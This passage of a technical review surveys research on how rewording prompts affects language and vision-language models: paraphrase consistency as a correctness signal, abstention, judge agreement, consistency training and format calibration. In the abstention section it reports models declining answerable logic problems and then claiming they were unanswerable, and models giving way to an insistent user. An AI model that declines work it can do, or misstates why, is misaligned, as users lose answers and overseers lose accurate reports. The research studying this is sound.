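*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which token confidence fails. Asked whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, GPT-3 gave the wrong answer, "no", with a probability of 92%. Two of four paraphrases got "yes", and the other two got "no" with a probability of at least 95% each. Sampling the original question again would mostly have repeated the error.

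Their score measures how far the paraphrases support the original answer:

c = Σ_i w_i · s(y_0, y_i) / Σ_i w_i

Here y_0 is the answer to the original question, y_i is the answer to paraphrase i, and s is the similarity of the two answers. The weight w_i is the similarity of the paraphrase to the original question, so loose paraphrases count for less. In the example, c is 0.5, which is low enough to justify abstaining but doesn't show which answer is right.

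Across five language models and four question-answering datasets, the method halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy compared with earlier methods. The benefit levelled off at about five altered prompts. The method also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, and this accounted for part of the gain.

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, applied the idea to questions about images. They first showed that confidence alone is not enough to decide when a model should abstain. On questions like those in its training data, the small VLM BLIP was almost always right once it declined to answer the 40% it was least confident about. On questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA) and questions that people wrote to fool such models (AdVQA), about 40% of its remaining answers were wrong even after it declined the least confident half.

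A second model then took the image and BLIP's answer and wrote new questions that should lead to the same answer. For the answer "water", these included "what is the man surfing on?" but also "where is the surfboard?". The second model was not given the original question, so many of its questions were not paraphrases. Even so, on all three datasets, BLIP's answers were more often right when they stayed the same across more of these questions. The link was weakest on AdVQA.

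A system that must choose which questions to answer gains little, if anything, from also requiring agreement across rephrasings. Using confidence alone, BLIP could answer 25% of the OK-VQA questions while keeping its error rate to 20%. Among questions on which all five rephrasings agreed, it could answer 44%, but these made up only about 40% of the dataset, so it would answer about 18% of all questions. Requiring just one rephrasing to agree gives roughly 26% by the same calculation, no real improvement over confidence alone. On AdVQA, at an error rate of 30%, BLIP could answer 9% of all questions but only 4% of those with full agreement.

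*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) directly measures how well stability predicts correctness, using NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 simple but tricky questions about photographs. A language model wrote ten rephrasings of each question and translated it into 11 languages. The researchers also altered each image in 27 ways, including shifts of a few pixels, rotations and overlaid text. The table gives results for the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was right on 78.7% of the unaltered questions. The last column can be calculated approximately from the others.

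| Answer unchanged by | Share of questions | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 67% | 85% | 66% |
| Translation | 61% | 87% | 66% |
| Image changes | 71% | 88% | 56% |
| Rephrasing and image changes | 55% | 89% | 66% |
| All three | 43% | 91% | 69% |

Stability under rephrasing is a real but modest sign that an answer is correct. A system that abstained whenever a rephrasing changed the answer would decline 33 out of 100 questions, about 22 of which the model would have answered correctly. Of the model's 21 errors, 10 would remain, which is slightly worse than in the invented example.

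Altering the image worked better than rephrasing the question: the model was more accurate while answering more questions. Adding the rephrasing test to the image test helped little. The model was right on about 85% of the questions that passed the image test but failed the rephrasing test, so abstaining on them mostly discards correct answers. Stability under image changes had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's confidence, compared with only 0.28 for stability under rephrasing. A signal weakly correlated with confidence could in principle add a lot to it, but much of what rephrasing adds here seems to be noise.

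The best result in the study combines several signals. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right, using only the stability of much smaller open models on the same question. At a precision of 92%, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, while Gemini's own confidence identified 21%. Since Gemini was right on 82% of the questions, this raises coverage, the share of questions answered, from about 19% to 36%. The classifier needed labelled examples, and all these models are now old.

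Coverage also depends on how many paraphrases the system tries. In PSF-Med, questions with more paraphrases were more likely to have at least one flip, and a system that abstains whenever its answers disagree would abstain on every question with a flip.

Disagreement between answers to paraphrased questions is less useful for catching errors when another defence has already made the model consistent. After Sadanandan and Behzadan's consistency training, MedGemma-4B still made 28 errors on the Boston questions but flipped on only 7, so abstaining on every question with a flip could have caught at most a quarter of the errors. A hospital that combines consistency training with abstention therefore needs a second signal for deciding when to abstain.

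### Keeping only the judgements that agree

Language models that judge other models' outputs can also abstain, by leaving contested cases ungraded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five such judges a grading prompt and four paraphrases of it. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.89 when a judge repeated the same prompt but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings (0.24 in another passage of the paper). People who graded from the same wordings reached 0.80.

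The researchers then combined the five scores in several ways and correlated the results with human scores on three datasets.

| Dataset | Most common score | Average score | Only cases with over 50% agreement | Agreed score, or the average where there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

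On all three datasets, the correlation was highest when only cases on which at least three of the five prompts agreed were kept. But the other columns cover all cases, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better method from that of a better subset. Across all the tasks that used a rating scale, only 58.7% of cases had that much agreement. If these three datasets are typical, the rule discarded about two in five of their cases.

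The last column gives results for the same agreed scores with every case kept, and on two of the three datasets they were worse than those from plain averaging. So most of the gain seems to come from dropping difficult cases. Some of the gain may be purely statistical, because judges probably agree more often on very good and very bad outputs, and removing the middle of a scale raises a correlation even when the errors stay the same size.

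Abstention can legitimately aim for higher accuracy on fewer cases. But abstaining is risky in an evaluation, because a comparison of two models on the uncontested cases may not hold for the contested ones. It would be safer to have people grade those. Subasic and colleagues also note that they did not test five runs of a single prompt, which might have produced some of the same gain.

They trained a small classifier to predict when the first judgement would match the consensus, so the system could skip the other prompts. They estimate that this cuts the average from five calls to about two, but the estimate applies the classifier's 69% success rate on stable cases to all cases, including unstable ones. On rating scales, where the first prompt matched a consensus only 44% of the time, their figures imply about three calls.

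### When the prompt changes the decision to abstain

The main objection to abstention is that it may depend on wording as much as the answers do. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on logic problems with definite true-or-false answers. When the prompt offered "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

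Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by only 6.2 points at most, and one model wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." When the researchers removed the option and asked the models the questions they had declined, the models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. When asked why they had abstained, the models attributed this to the problem being unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. In 40.6% of cases, a separate classifier found that the model's written reasoning had reached the correct answer before the model chose "Unknown".

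The problems the models declined, however, tended to be harder than average. Without the "Unknown" option, the models averaged 79% accuracy on all the problems. With it, they were right on about 91% of those they still answered. They also chose "Unknown" much more often on a separate set of problems that had no answer. Adding the option had almost no effect on ordinary multiple-choice tests and a weaker effect in larger Gemma models. The prompt seems to strongly influence how often a model abstains, while difficulty still affects which problems it declines. This is a serious fault if a hospital needs a fixed error rate, because adding an option to the prompt gives no control over the threshold for abstaining.

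Changing the prompt can also help. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered images and questions so that the questions could no longer be answered reliably. With a standard prompt that allowed abstention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable questions in one part of the benchmark. A stronger prompt that spelled out the consequences of a wrong answer raised this to 41.7% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only one point. For GPT-5, the same change raised correct abstention from 4.9% to 37.2% but lowered accuracy by 6.5 points.

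Earlier remarks in a conversation can make a model abstain more or less often. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open models a question, a wrong answer that the model had previously produced, and passages on the topic that did not contain the correct answer, so abstaining was usually the sensible response. Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 points when the wrong answer appeared as its own confident statement. Of 383 questions that Gemma had declined without that statement, it repeated the wrong answer on 160 when the statement was included.

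When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5, and barely changed for Gemma. The fourth model, Nemotron, almost never abstained in any version. Even when the passages contained the correct answer, gpt-oss's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4% with the insistent user. When it lost a correct answer, it more often abstained than agreed with the user.

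Pagadala and colleagues point out that the insistent version changes the speaker as well as the wording. It also asks for confirmation, and their scoring may count a refusal to confirm as an abstention. The other two experiments added an option or a penalty, so they also changed more than the wording. Together, the three experiments are good evidence that prompts affect abstention, but none measures how often a true paraphrase turns an answer into an abstention.

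### Taking the decision out of the prompt

One approach is to let the model answer every question and use separate software to decide whether to show the answer. The prompt then contains no "Unknown" option that could sway the model, and engineers can set the threshold for showing an answer according to the error rate they want. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that even simple confidence thresholds did better than the standard prompt, although they chose those thresholds after seeing the results.

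An external threshold is still applied to a score that depends on the wording. Averaging over paraphrases can make this worse. In the pleural effusion case, the average of the two margins is about 4.1, or 98% confidence in "yes", which hides the disagreement. Under a stricter rule, the model would answer only if every wording gives the same answer and each margin clears the threshold. The model would then abstain in this case, but it would also answer fewer questions overall and need an extra query for each paraphrase. The threshold also has to be set using held-out questions that went through the same set of paraphrases.

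Feature steering is another reply, and it acts inside the model. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, used a sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Sadanandan and Behzadan found Feature 3818. They looked for features that were active when a VLM correctly declined a question and others that were active when it answered correctly. While the model reads the prompt, their method changes its internal state h to

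h̃ = h + g · α · (Σ_abstain d_j − Σ_answer d_j)

where d_j is the direction of feature j and α sets the strength. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the abstention features are already active, which protects questions that the model should answer.

They tested the method with the VLM LLaVA-1.6 on UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images. The last column is the harmonic mean of the first two, 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either is low.

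| Method | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Prompt encouraging abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Best threshold method | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 |
| Feature steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |
| Feature steering and the prompt | 4.0% | 95.8% | 7.6 |

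The prompt made the model decline almost every question, which supports the objection to prompted abstention. Feature steering scored best, but it beat the best threshold method by only 1.4 points and steering without the autoencoder by only 0.5. On a second benchmark, it did better than the threshold methods when the question didn't fit the image (57.6% against 54.9%), but clearly worse when the correct option was missing (30.2% against 41.3%).

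Steering is also a weak reply to the objection. Adding the abstention prompt to the steered model cut correct answers from 31.5% to 4.0%, so the model was still highly sensitive to its instructions. Hasanov and colleagues built their method to detect missing or mismatched evidence, not unstable answers. The question "Is there pleural effusion?" fits a chest X-ray and has a correct answer, so features that respond to a mismatch may stay inactive even when a paraphrase would change the model's answer.

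## Whether trained robustness carries over to new wordings and tasks

Training on paraphrases is of limited use if the model handles only the wordings it was trained on. Researchers who design special loss functions report that their gains carry over. Hejabi and colleagues, for example, trained a model with Flip-Flop Consistency on one dataset at a time and tested it on others. Average F1 rose in 74 of 80 training-test dataset pairs, and agreement between templates rose in 64. Results also improved on templates withheld from training.

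These figures compare the trained model with the same model before training. They are good evidence that something carried over, but ordinary training on the same templates might have done as well. A fairer test would be to train two models on the same wordings, one with the special loss and one without, and evaluate both on wordings and tasks that neither has seen. The special loss would justify its extra complexity if it did clearly better, but plain training would be preferable if the two tied. If both models still did badly on new wordings, that would matter more than which loss was used.

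Experiments with such a control have given mixed results. Wu and colleagues' reward models and Aissi and colleagues' game-playing agents did better with a special loss than with added wordings alone. But when Li and colleagues trained a robot model on paraphrases, it handled withheld instructions as well as familiar ones, and adding a consistency loss made no measurable difference. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) also reports transfer from data alone. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases of questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset made its answers to PopQA questions more reliably correct. Both datasets contain short factual questions, so this shows transfer to new questions but not to a new kind of task.

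### A comparison on unseen tasks

The broadest controlled test comes from Sadrieh and Štefánik's *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026). They trained four language models, two with about a billion parameters or fewer and two with 8 billion, on 48 datasets covering question answering, summarisation, sentiment and topic classification. They then tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or which noun a pronoun refers to.

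Each dataset came with several templates written by people. In one test question, someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked, and there are two possible causes to choose from. One template for this question is "Select the most plausible cause", and another is "I am hesitating between two options. Help me choose the more likely cause". Sadrieh and Štefánik checked the templates by hand and removed those that changed the task.

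They compared four ways of putting templates into batches, the groups of examples from which a model computes each update:

- *Single* uses one template per dataset throughout.
- *Shuffled* mixes all templates and examples at random.
- *All in one batch* puts every template of an example into the same batch.
- *One at a time* uses only one template in each batch but covers all of them over the course of training.

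They also trained models with PPCL (Qiang and colleagues' consistency loss) and CoIN (Yan and colleagues' contrastive loss). The score is Rouge-L, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the correct answer's word sequence appears in the model's answer. The table gives the average over all templates, followed by the score with the worst template for each dataset.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
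|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| Shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
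| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

Training on several templates clearly helped the two small models. With one template per batch, Llama3.2-1B's worst-template score rose from 0.210 to 0.363. Five passes through the single-template data raised it only to 0.242, so extra training steps don't explain the gain. Qwen3-8B also improved, but Llama3.1-8B's average hardly changed, and its worst-template score fell with every method except CoIN.

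The special losses, PPCL and CoIN, rarely did better than the simpler methods. On the two small models, both had lower worst-template scores than training with one template per batch. PPCL also puts all of an example's templates into one batch, so that row is its closest control. Compared with it, the PPCL loss seems to have hurt the small models' worst-template scores and barely changed the large models' results. PPCL and CoIN had to leave out templates that expect differently worded answers, but this made little difference, since a shuffled run with the same restriction did about as well as the full one.

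There are two main exceptions. CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3-8B, by half a point over shuffled training. PPCL did best on Llama3.1-8B by another metric, rank accuracy, which is how often the model gives the correct option the highest probability. PPCL averaged 58.7%, compared with 56.4% for shuffled training.

### How large the remaining gap is

Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of the average score, depending on the training method. Judging from the published scores, single-template training produced the 57% gap, and the methods using several templates produced gaps of about 40% to 47%. Training on several templates therefore reduces the gap but leaves most of it in place.

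Part of the gap comes from how models word their answers. A model that picks the right option but expresses it in words other than those the template specifies scores no points under Rouge-L. Llama3.2-1B's original worst-template score of 0.210 is about half of what random guessing among the permitted answers would score, so the model must often have failed to give a permitted answer. With rank accuracy, which rules out such failures, the gap for Qwen3-8B with one template per batch was 0.068, compared with 0.298 by Rouge-L.

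Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L because people use these models to write answers, not to rank a list of options. That is reasonable, and the rank scores are also hard to trust because they are close to what guessing would achieve. Guessing would average about 42% on these 11 datasets, and Qwen3-8B scored about 50% with every training method. The small differences between methods may partly reflect how little the model got right by this measure. The same doubt applies to PPCL's win on Llama3.1-8B, although the score there, 58.7%, is further above guessing.

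The scores of the best and worst templates can also differ by chance. Some datasets have 15 templates, and the smallest has only 56 questions. Even if all 15 templates were equally good on average, one would probably score several points higher than another on so few questions.

Training may not be necessary if a model already follows instructions well. When Sadrieh and Štefánik put four worked examples in each prompt, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.660 on average and 0.469 with the worst template, close to the best trained versions. The untrained Llama models did much worse. Worked examples also make every query longer, while training is done only once.

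### Why the special losses added so little

A special loss can fail because it doesn't have its intended effect during training, because that effect doesn't carry over, or because the effect doesn't make answers more robust. To distinguish these causes, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the quantity each loss is meant to change, both on new examples from the training datasets and on the unseen tasks.

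The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence that PPCL penalises, measured between templates at the first word of Llama3.2-1B's answers.

| Training | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| All in one batch | 0.026 | 0.081 |
| One at a time | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

PPCL had the lowest divergence on the training tasks but the highest on the unseen tasks. Even on the training tasks, plain training on several templates achieved almost all of the same reduction. PPCL did better on Llama3.1-8B, where its divergence on unseen tasks was well below that of single-template training but slightly above that of the all-in-one-batch method. On the Qwen models, it didn't have the lowest divergence even on the training tasks.

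CoIN failed in another way. It targets the similarity between two templated versions of one example minus the similarity between two different examples. On the unseen tasks, this difference was 0.74 to 0.79 at the last token of the answer, while no other method exceeded 0.063, so the effect carried over to new tasks. At the end of the prompt, however, CoIN's difference on Llama3.2-1B was only 0.21, lower than the 0.26 from training with one template per batch.

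Sadrieh tried to fix this in the thesis by applying CoIN's loss at the end of the prompt when training the two small models. The difference at that position rose to 0.61 in both, but the average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B and 4.4 points on Qwen3-0.6B. Answers varied across templates as much as before or slightly more. This is stronger evidence against the contrastive approach than the original failure, because the models learned to group prompts by meaning before answering but became no more robust.

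Across training methods, lower divergence was associated with less variation between templates on the training tasks, with a correlation of 0.71, but the correlation was only 0.13 on the unseen tasks. A developer who sees PPCL's loss fall steadily during training could therefore learn almost nothing about how the model will handle new tasks.

### Limits of the comparison

All the models are small by current standards, and most of the test tasks have short answers from a fixed list. Larger models might benefit more from a special loss, and rewording might affect essays or long chains of reasoning differently. The tests also use only text, so they can't show whether robustness carries over to new images or medical findings.

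Sadrieh and Štefánik used PPCL and CoIN to represent two families of methods, and didn't test others in those families, such as Aissi and colleagues' contrastive loss or Flip-Flop Consistency. They chose the learning rate separately for each loss and model, but took CoIN's other settings from the original paper without tuning them. They tuned the weight of PPCL's consistency term only on the two small models. On Qwen3-0.6B, results were similar for weights from 0.1 to 10, so a poor choice of weight probably doesn't explain PPCL's results there. The 8-billion-parameter models might have benefited from different weights.

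The smaller differences in the results table, such as CoIN's half-point lead on Qwen3-8B, may not be reliable. The significance tests resample the test questions, which accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs. When Llama3.1-8B was trained with one template per batch, its score on the training tasks rose and fell by up to ten points between checkpoints.

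### Conflicting gradients

Sadrieh and Štefánik explain the differences between the batch methods by conflicts between the templates' gradients. Suppose a model has three parameters, and two templates of the same question give these gradients:

g₁ = (4, 2, −1)

g₂ = (4, −1, 2)

The templates agree on the first parameter but would move the other two in opposite directions, so the signs conflict on two of three parameters, or 67%. The cosine similarity of the gradients is 12/21, or 0.57, so they still point in broadly the same direction. Their average is

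ḡ = (4, 0.5, 0.5)

Each gradient has a length of 4.58, but their average has a length of 4.06. This loss of about 11% comes entirely from cancellation in the two contested parameters.

The measurements on real models look similar. Signs conflicted on 57% of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B, the figure highlighted in Sadrieh's thesis, and on 64% of the trained parameters in Llama3.1-8B. The mean cosine similarity was about 0.54 in both. In Llama3.1-8B, sign conflict fell from about 80% in the first layer to 56% in the last. This fits the idea that early layers respond more to the exact words, and may be related to Sadanandan and Behzadan's finding that training early layers stabilised MedGemma most.

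The conflict is real, but it is less clear that it does much harm. The percentage counts any difference in sign, even between changes too small to matter. It also rises with the number of templates, since a conflict is counted even if only one template differs in sign from the rest. Putting the templates in separate batches doesn't remove the conflict, because one update can partly undo the previous one.

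The scores don't clearly favour giving each template its own batch. Sadrieh and Štefánik argue that putting all templates in one batch narrows the gap mainly by lowering the best scores. But in their results this method had a higher worst-template score than one template per batch on three of the four models, including 0.379 against 0.363 on Llama3.2-1B. Its average and best scores were slightly lower. It also fits fewer different examples into each batch, which could lower performance even if the gradients don't conflict.

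The two studies differ on which simple method is best. In the paper, using one template per batch had a higher average than shuffling on three of the four models. In Sadrieh's thesis, where every method used the restricted set of templates, shuffling did better on three of four. For a developer, the choice between them probably matters less than using several templates. Sadrieh found that each added template tended to help less than the one before, and that choosing a single good template was no substitute for using several, because the best template for one model often wasn't the best for another.

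### Which template fails depends on the question

The thesis also questions using the gap between the best and worst templates as the main measure of robustness. Developers could avoid a few templates that were bad for every question, but this would not work if each template failed on different questions. In that case, the gap would also miss many of the errors that depend on wording.

To separate these cases, Sadrieh compares two ranges. The global range is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores on a dataset. The local range is the difference between the best and worst scores on a single question, averaged over all questions. The interaction share is

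ρ = 1 − global range / local range

Suppose template A gets eight of ten questions right. If template B gets only four of those eight right and nothing else, the local and global ranges are both 0.4 and ρ is zero, because A is right on every question where the two differ. If B instead gets eight right, including the two that A misses, the templates differ on four questions. The local range is still 0.4, but the global range is zero, so ρ is 100%.

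The share ρ averaged 54% across the models and test datasets. It was above 70% for Llama3.2-1B on WiC, which tests word meaning, and on ANLI, which asks deliberately hard questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most likely continuation of a passage, ρ averaged only 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question. It was lower in the larger of the two Llama models (53% versus 57%) and in the larger of the two Qwen models (41% versus 66%).

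The 54% figure depends on the set of templates. One wrong answer among 15 templates is enough to put the local range for that question at its maximum, so adding templates tends to push ρ up. The thesis also describes the result as a share of variability, although the measure compares ranges, not variances. Still, the main point is convincing. A hospital that tests ten wordings and adopts the best one would still get errors on questions for which a different wording works better.

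### Merging gradients instead of averaging them

Sadrieh developed two methods to resolve the sign conflicts during training. Prompt-TIES processes the gradients from an example's templates in three steps:

1. Set the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values across templates and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the values with that sign.

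Without the first step, the totals in the three-parameter example are 8, 1 and 1, so all three signs are positive. Averaging only the positive values gives (4, 2, 2) instead of (4, 0.5, 0.5). Prompt-DARE differs only in the first step, where it sets a random 20% of the values to zero and scales up the rest to compensate.

The main measure of success is the variance of a question's score across templates. Sadrieh includes only questions the model gets right with at least one template, since otherwise a model that always fails would look perfectly stable. On the two small models, which were fully fine-tuned, both methods roughly halved this variance compared with the other methods, to about 0.06. For answers scored as right or wrong, that corresponds to one template in 15 giving a different result from the rest.

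On Qwen3-0.6B, the merging methods also had the best average score, but on Llama3.2-1B they lost some accuracy. They did not produce the best worst-template scores. Sadrieh also examined six questions on which a model trained with shuffled templates had been especially unstable. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model's answers to four of them no longer changed with the template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

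Sadrieh attributes the improvement to a weaker interaction between templates and questions. The evidence for this is thin, since ρ fell only from 53.5% with shuffled training to 50.5% with Prompt-TIES. Part of the improvement could come from larger or differently scaled updates. In the three-parameter example, the merged gradient has length 4.9, longer than either original. Sadrieh also didn't tune the learning rate for the merging methods, and cites large studies of multi-task training in which well-tuned averaging matched more elaborate ways of combining gradients.

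The advantage disappeared on the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA updates lack a common coordinate system, so comparing them parameter by parameter makes little sense. This is a known problem when engineers merge adapters from separate training runs, but here all the templates' gradients refer to the same adapter, so it is not clear that the problem arises. Model size could also be responsible, since Sadrieh did not fully fine-tune any 8-billion-parameter model. Either way, the method has not yet worked on large models trained with LoRA, where developers would most want it, because LoRA is the usual way to adapt a large model with limited compute.

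### Changes of format

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared training with methods that leave the model unchanged, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They mostly tested changes in layout. They varied capital letters, spacing, separators and the labels of answer options, so "Question: … Answer: …" might become "QUESTION- … ANSWER- …". None of these changes rewords the question, as replacing "effusion" with "fluid" would.

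The baseline was a prompt with two worked examples. For each method, the researchers counted the models on which it significantly changed the spread, meaning the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats.

| Method | Effect on accuracy | Models with a smaller spread |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | Higher on all eight models | 6 of 8 |
| Averaging probabilities over five formats | Lower | 4 of 8 |
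| LoRA on varied formats | Much higher | 1 of 8 |

LoRA raised accuracy because it was the only one of these methods with access to correct answers, but it left the spread unchanged on six models and increased it on one. Seleznyov and colleagues report that adding PPCL's consistency loss to LoRA gave lower accuracy and a larger spread than LoRA alone.

This seems to conflict with the gains that Sadrieh and Štefánik found from varied templates. Different baselines probably explain much of the difference. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared varied templates with training on one template, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions and gave them examples in the same format as the question. Seleznyov and colleagues also found their largest gains on the two smallest models, which they trained without LoRA. The two studies reached the same conclusion about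 special losses.

Batch Calibration, the most successful method, corrects for a model's general preference for certain answers. For a yes/no question, it amounts to subtracting the average margin of a batch of questions:

m′(x) = m(x) − (1/B) Σ_i m(x_i)

If a format raises every margin by 2, the average also rises by 2, so subtracting the average removes the effect exactly. The correction needs the model's probabilities, but no labels and almost no extra computation.

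Batch Calibration assumes that the answers are fairly balanced. If "no" is correct for 90% of the questions and the model mostly answers "no", the average margin is well below zero, and subtracting it changes some correct "no" answers to "yes". When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct 90% of the time, the method lost its advantage over the baseline and ranked slightly below it. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, so a radiology department would have to adjust the method to the expected share of positive cases or risk many false alarms.

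LoRA's effects changed little when familiar format elements were combined in new ways. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the training had hardly improved robustness in the first place. When the training data came from a different collection of short-answer tasks, accuracy fell below the untrained baseline. The accuracy gain therefore depended heavily on training with similar tasks, although other data or settings might have done better.

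Two larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, were much less sensitive to format on a subset of ten tasks. Their average spreads were 3.2 and 4.5 points, compared with 16 to 19 for two smaller models, though their spreads still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. A majority vote over formats reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases and lowered the averages to 1.8 and 2.8 points.

### Removing a systematic shift

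Several of the same researchers returned to the problem a year later. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, argue that small changes to a prompt do more than add random noise. They also shift the model's internal values in a consistent direction. If M(x) is the value for the original prompt and x′ is an altered version, the average shift is

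b(x) = E[M(x′) − M(x)]

This resembles the shared bias that Li and colleagues found in their robot models, which voting over paraphrases could not remove. Zhou and colleagues run the model on pairs of original and altered prompts and fit a linear formula that predicts the shift from the model's internal state. They then subtract the predicted shift, b(x), from the model's output, M(x). Fitting the formula requires access to the model's internals but not to correct answers, and the model needs no retraining.

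Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were tested on nine classification tasks, using cases chosen because altered prompts had lowered accuracy. The test formats differed from those used for fitting. A separate test added typing errors, invisible characters and markup to the text. The table gives relative changes in balanced accuracy, averaged over tasks.

| Alteration | Model | Lost through alteration | Share of loss recovered | Change on original prompts |
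|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Format | Olmo | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Format | Qwen | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Text | Llama | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text | Olmo | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Text | Qwen | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

For Qwen, the correction carried over to new formats almost completely, with only a modest downside. For Llama, the share recovered varied so much between tasks that the average of 20.1% means little. The losses on unaltered prompts are a serious drawback in the text test. Llama regained about two thirds of the performance it had lost to typing errors and similar changes, but it lost 16.4% on unaltered prompts, so the correction is not worthwhile unless most users make such errors. Engineers can limit this loss by adding a term to the fitting step, but doing so weakens the correction.

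The method also works on answers longer than one word if it corrects the model's internal states instead of its final scores. In a small test with altered text, correcting layer 8 of Qwen recovered between 69% and 112% of the lost performance on four tasks, including maths problems and summaries. A figure above 100% means the model did better than with the original prompts. Correcting layer 32, near the end of the model, made performance worse on all four tasks.

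Zhou and colleagues fit a separate correction for each task, so their results show transfer to new formats but not to new tasks. They also didn't test paraphrases. A shift that is roughly the same for every change of punctuation should be easy to learn, but replacing one medical term with another may shift the model differently for each term. Sadrieh found that the worst template usually depends on the question, which suggests that a single correction would remove only part of the error.

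## Whether a consistent answer still uses the evidence

A radiology model that has learned which findings are common can answer without using the X-ray, and a robot can do the usual task for a scene regardless of its instructions. Both behaviours stay the same when the prompt is paraphrased. A defence can therefore lower the flip rate by making the model worse, as training on consistency alone did to MedGemma-4B.

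Such a model lacks grounding, meaning its answer doesn't depend on the image, scene or instruction that should determine it. Researchers test grounding by making a change that should alter the answer and checking whether the answer changes, whereas a paraphrase test changes the input in a way that should leave the answer the same.

### Removing or swapping the X-ray

For PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan asked each question about the real X-ray and again about a uniform grey image, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. They also replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, chosen at random, and counted how often the answer changed.

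Neither number has an obvious target, because both depend on how common the finding is. Suppose a share p of the X-rays show it. A perfect model changes its answer after a random swap only if exactly one of the two X-rays shows the finding, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is one half, but only 18% when p is one tenth. If the same model answers "no" to a grey picture, it keeps its original answer 50% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. A perfect model can therefore look as if it ignores the image when the finding is rare. It is safer to compare models on the same questions, as in this table of results for 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present in the Boston X-rays.

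| Model | Same answer with a grey image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 66.4% | 30.8% | 18.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 85.0% | 19.6% | 9.4% |
| CheXagent | 71.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

The larger MedGemma model flips half as often as the smaller one, but its answers depend less on the X-ray. It would look like the better choice on flip rate alone, even though it is less accurate on the Boston images, at 76.7% compared with 88.3% for the smaller model. The difference in flip rates is uncertain, because the larger model flips more often in PSF-Med's filtered pair-level results, but the difference in image use doesn't depend on the flip rates.

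Sadanandan and Behzadan describe a tension between consistency and use of the image, but three models are too few to establish it. CheXagent also doesn't fit the pattern, because it flips its answers most often yet uses the image less than MedGemma-4B does.

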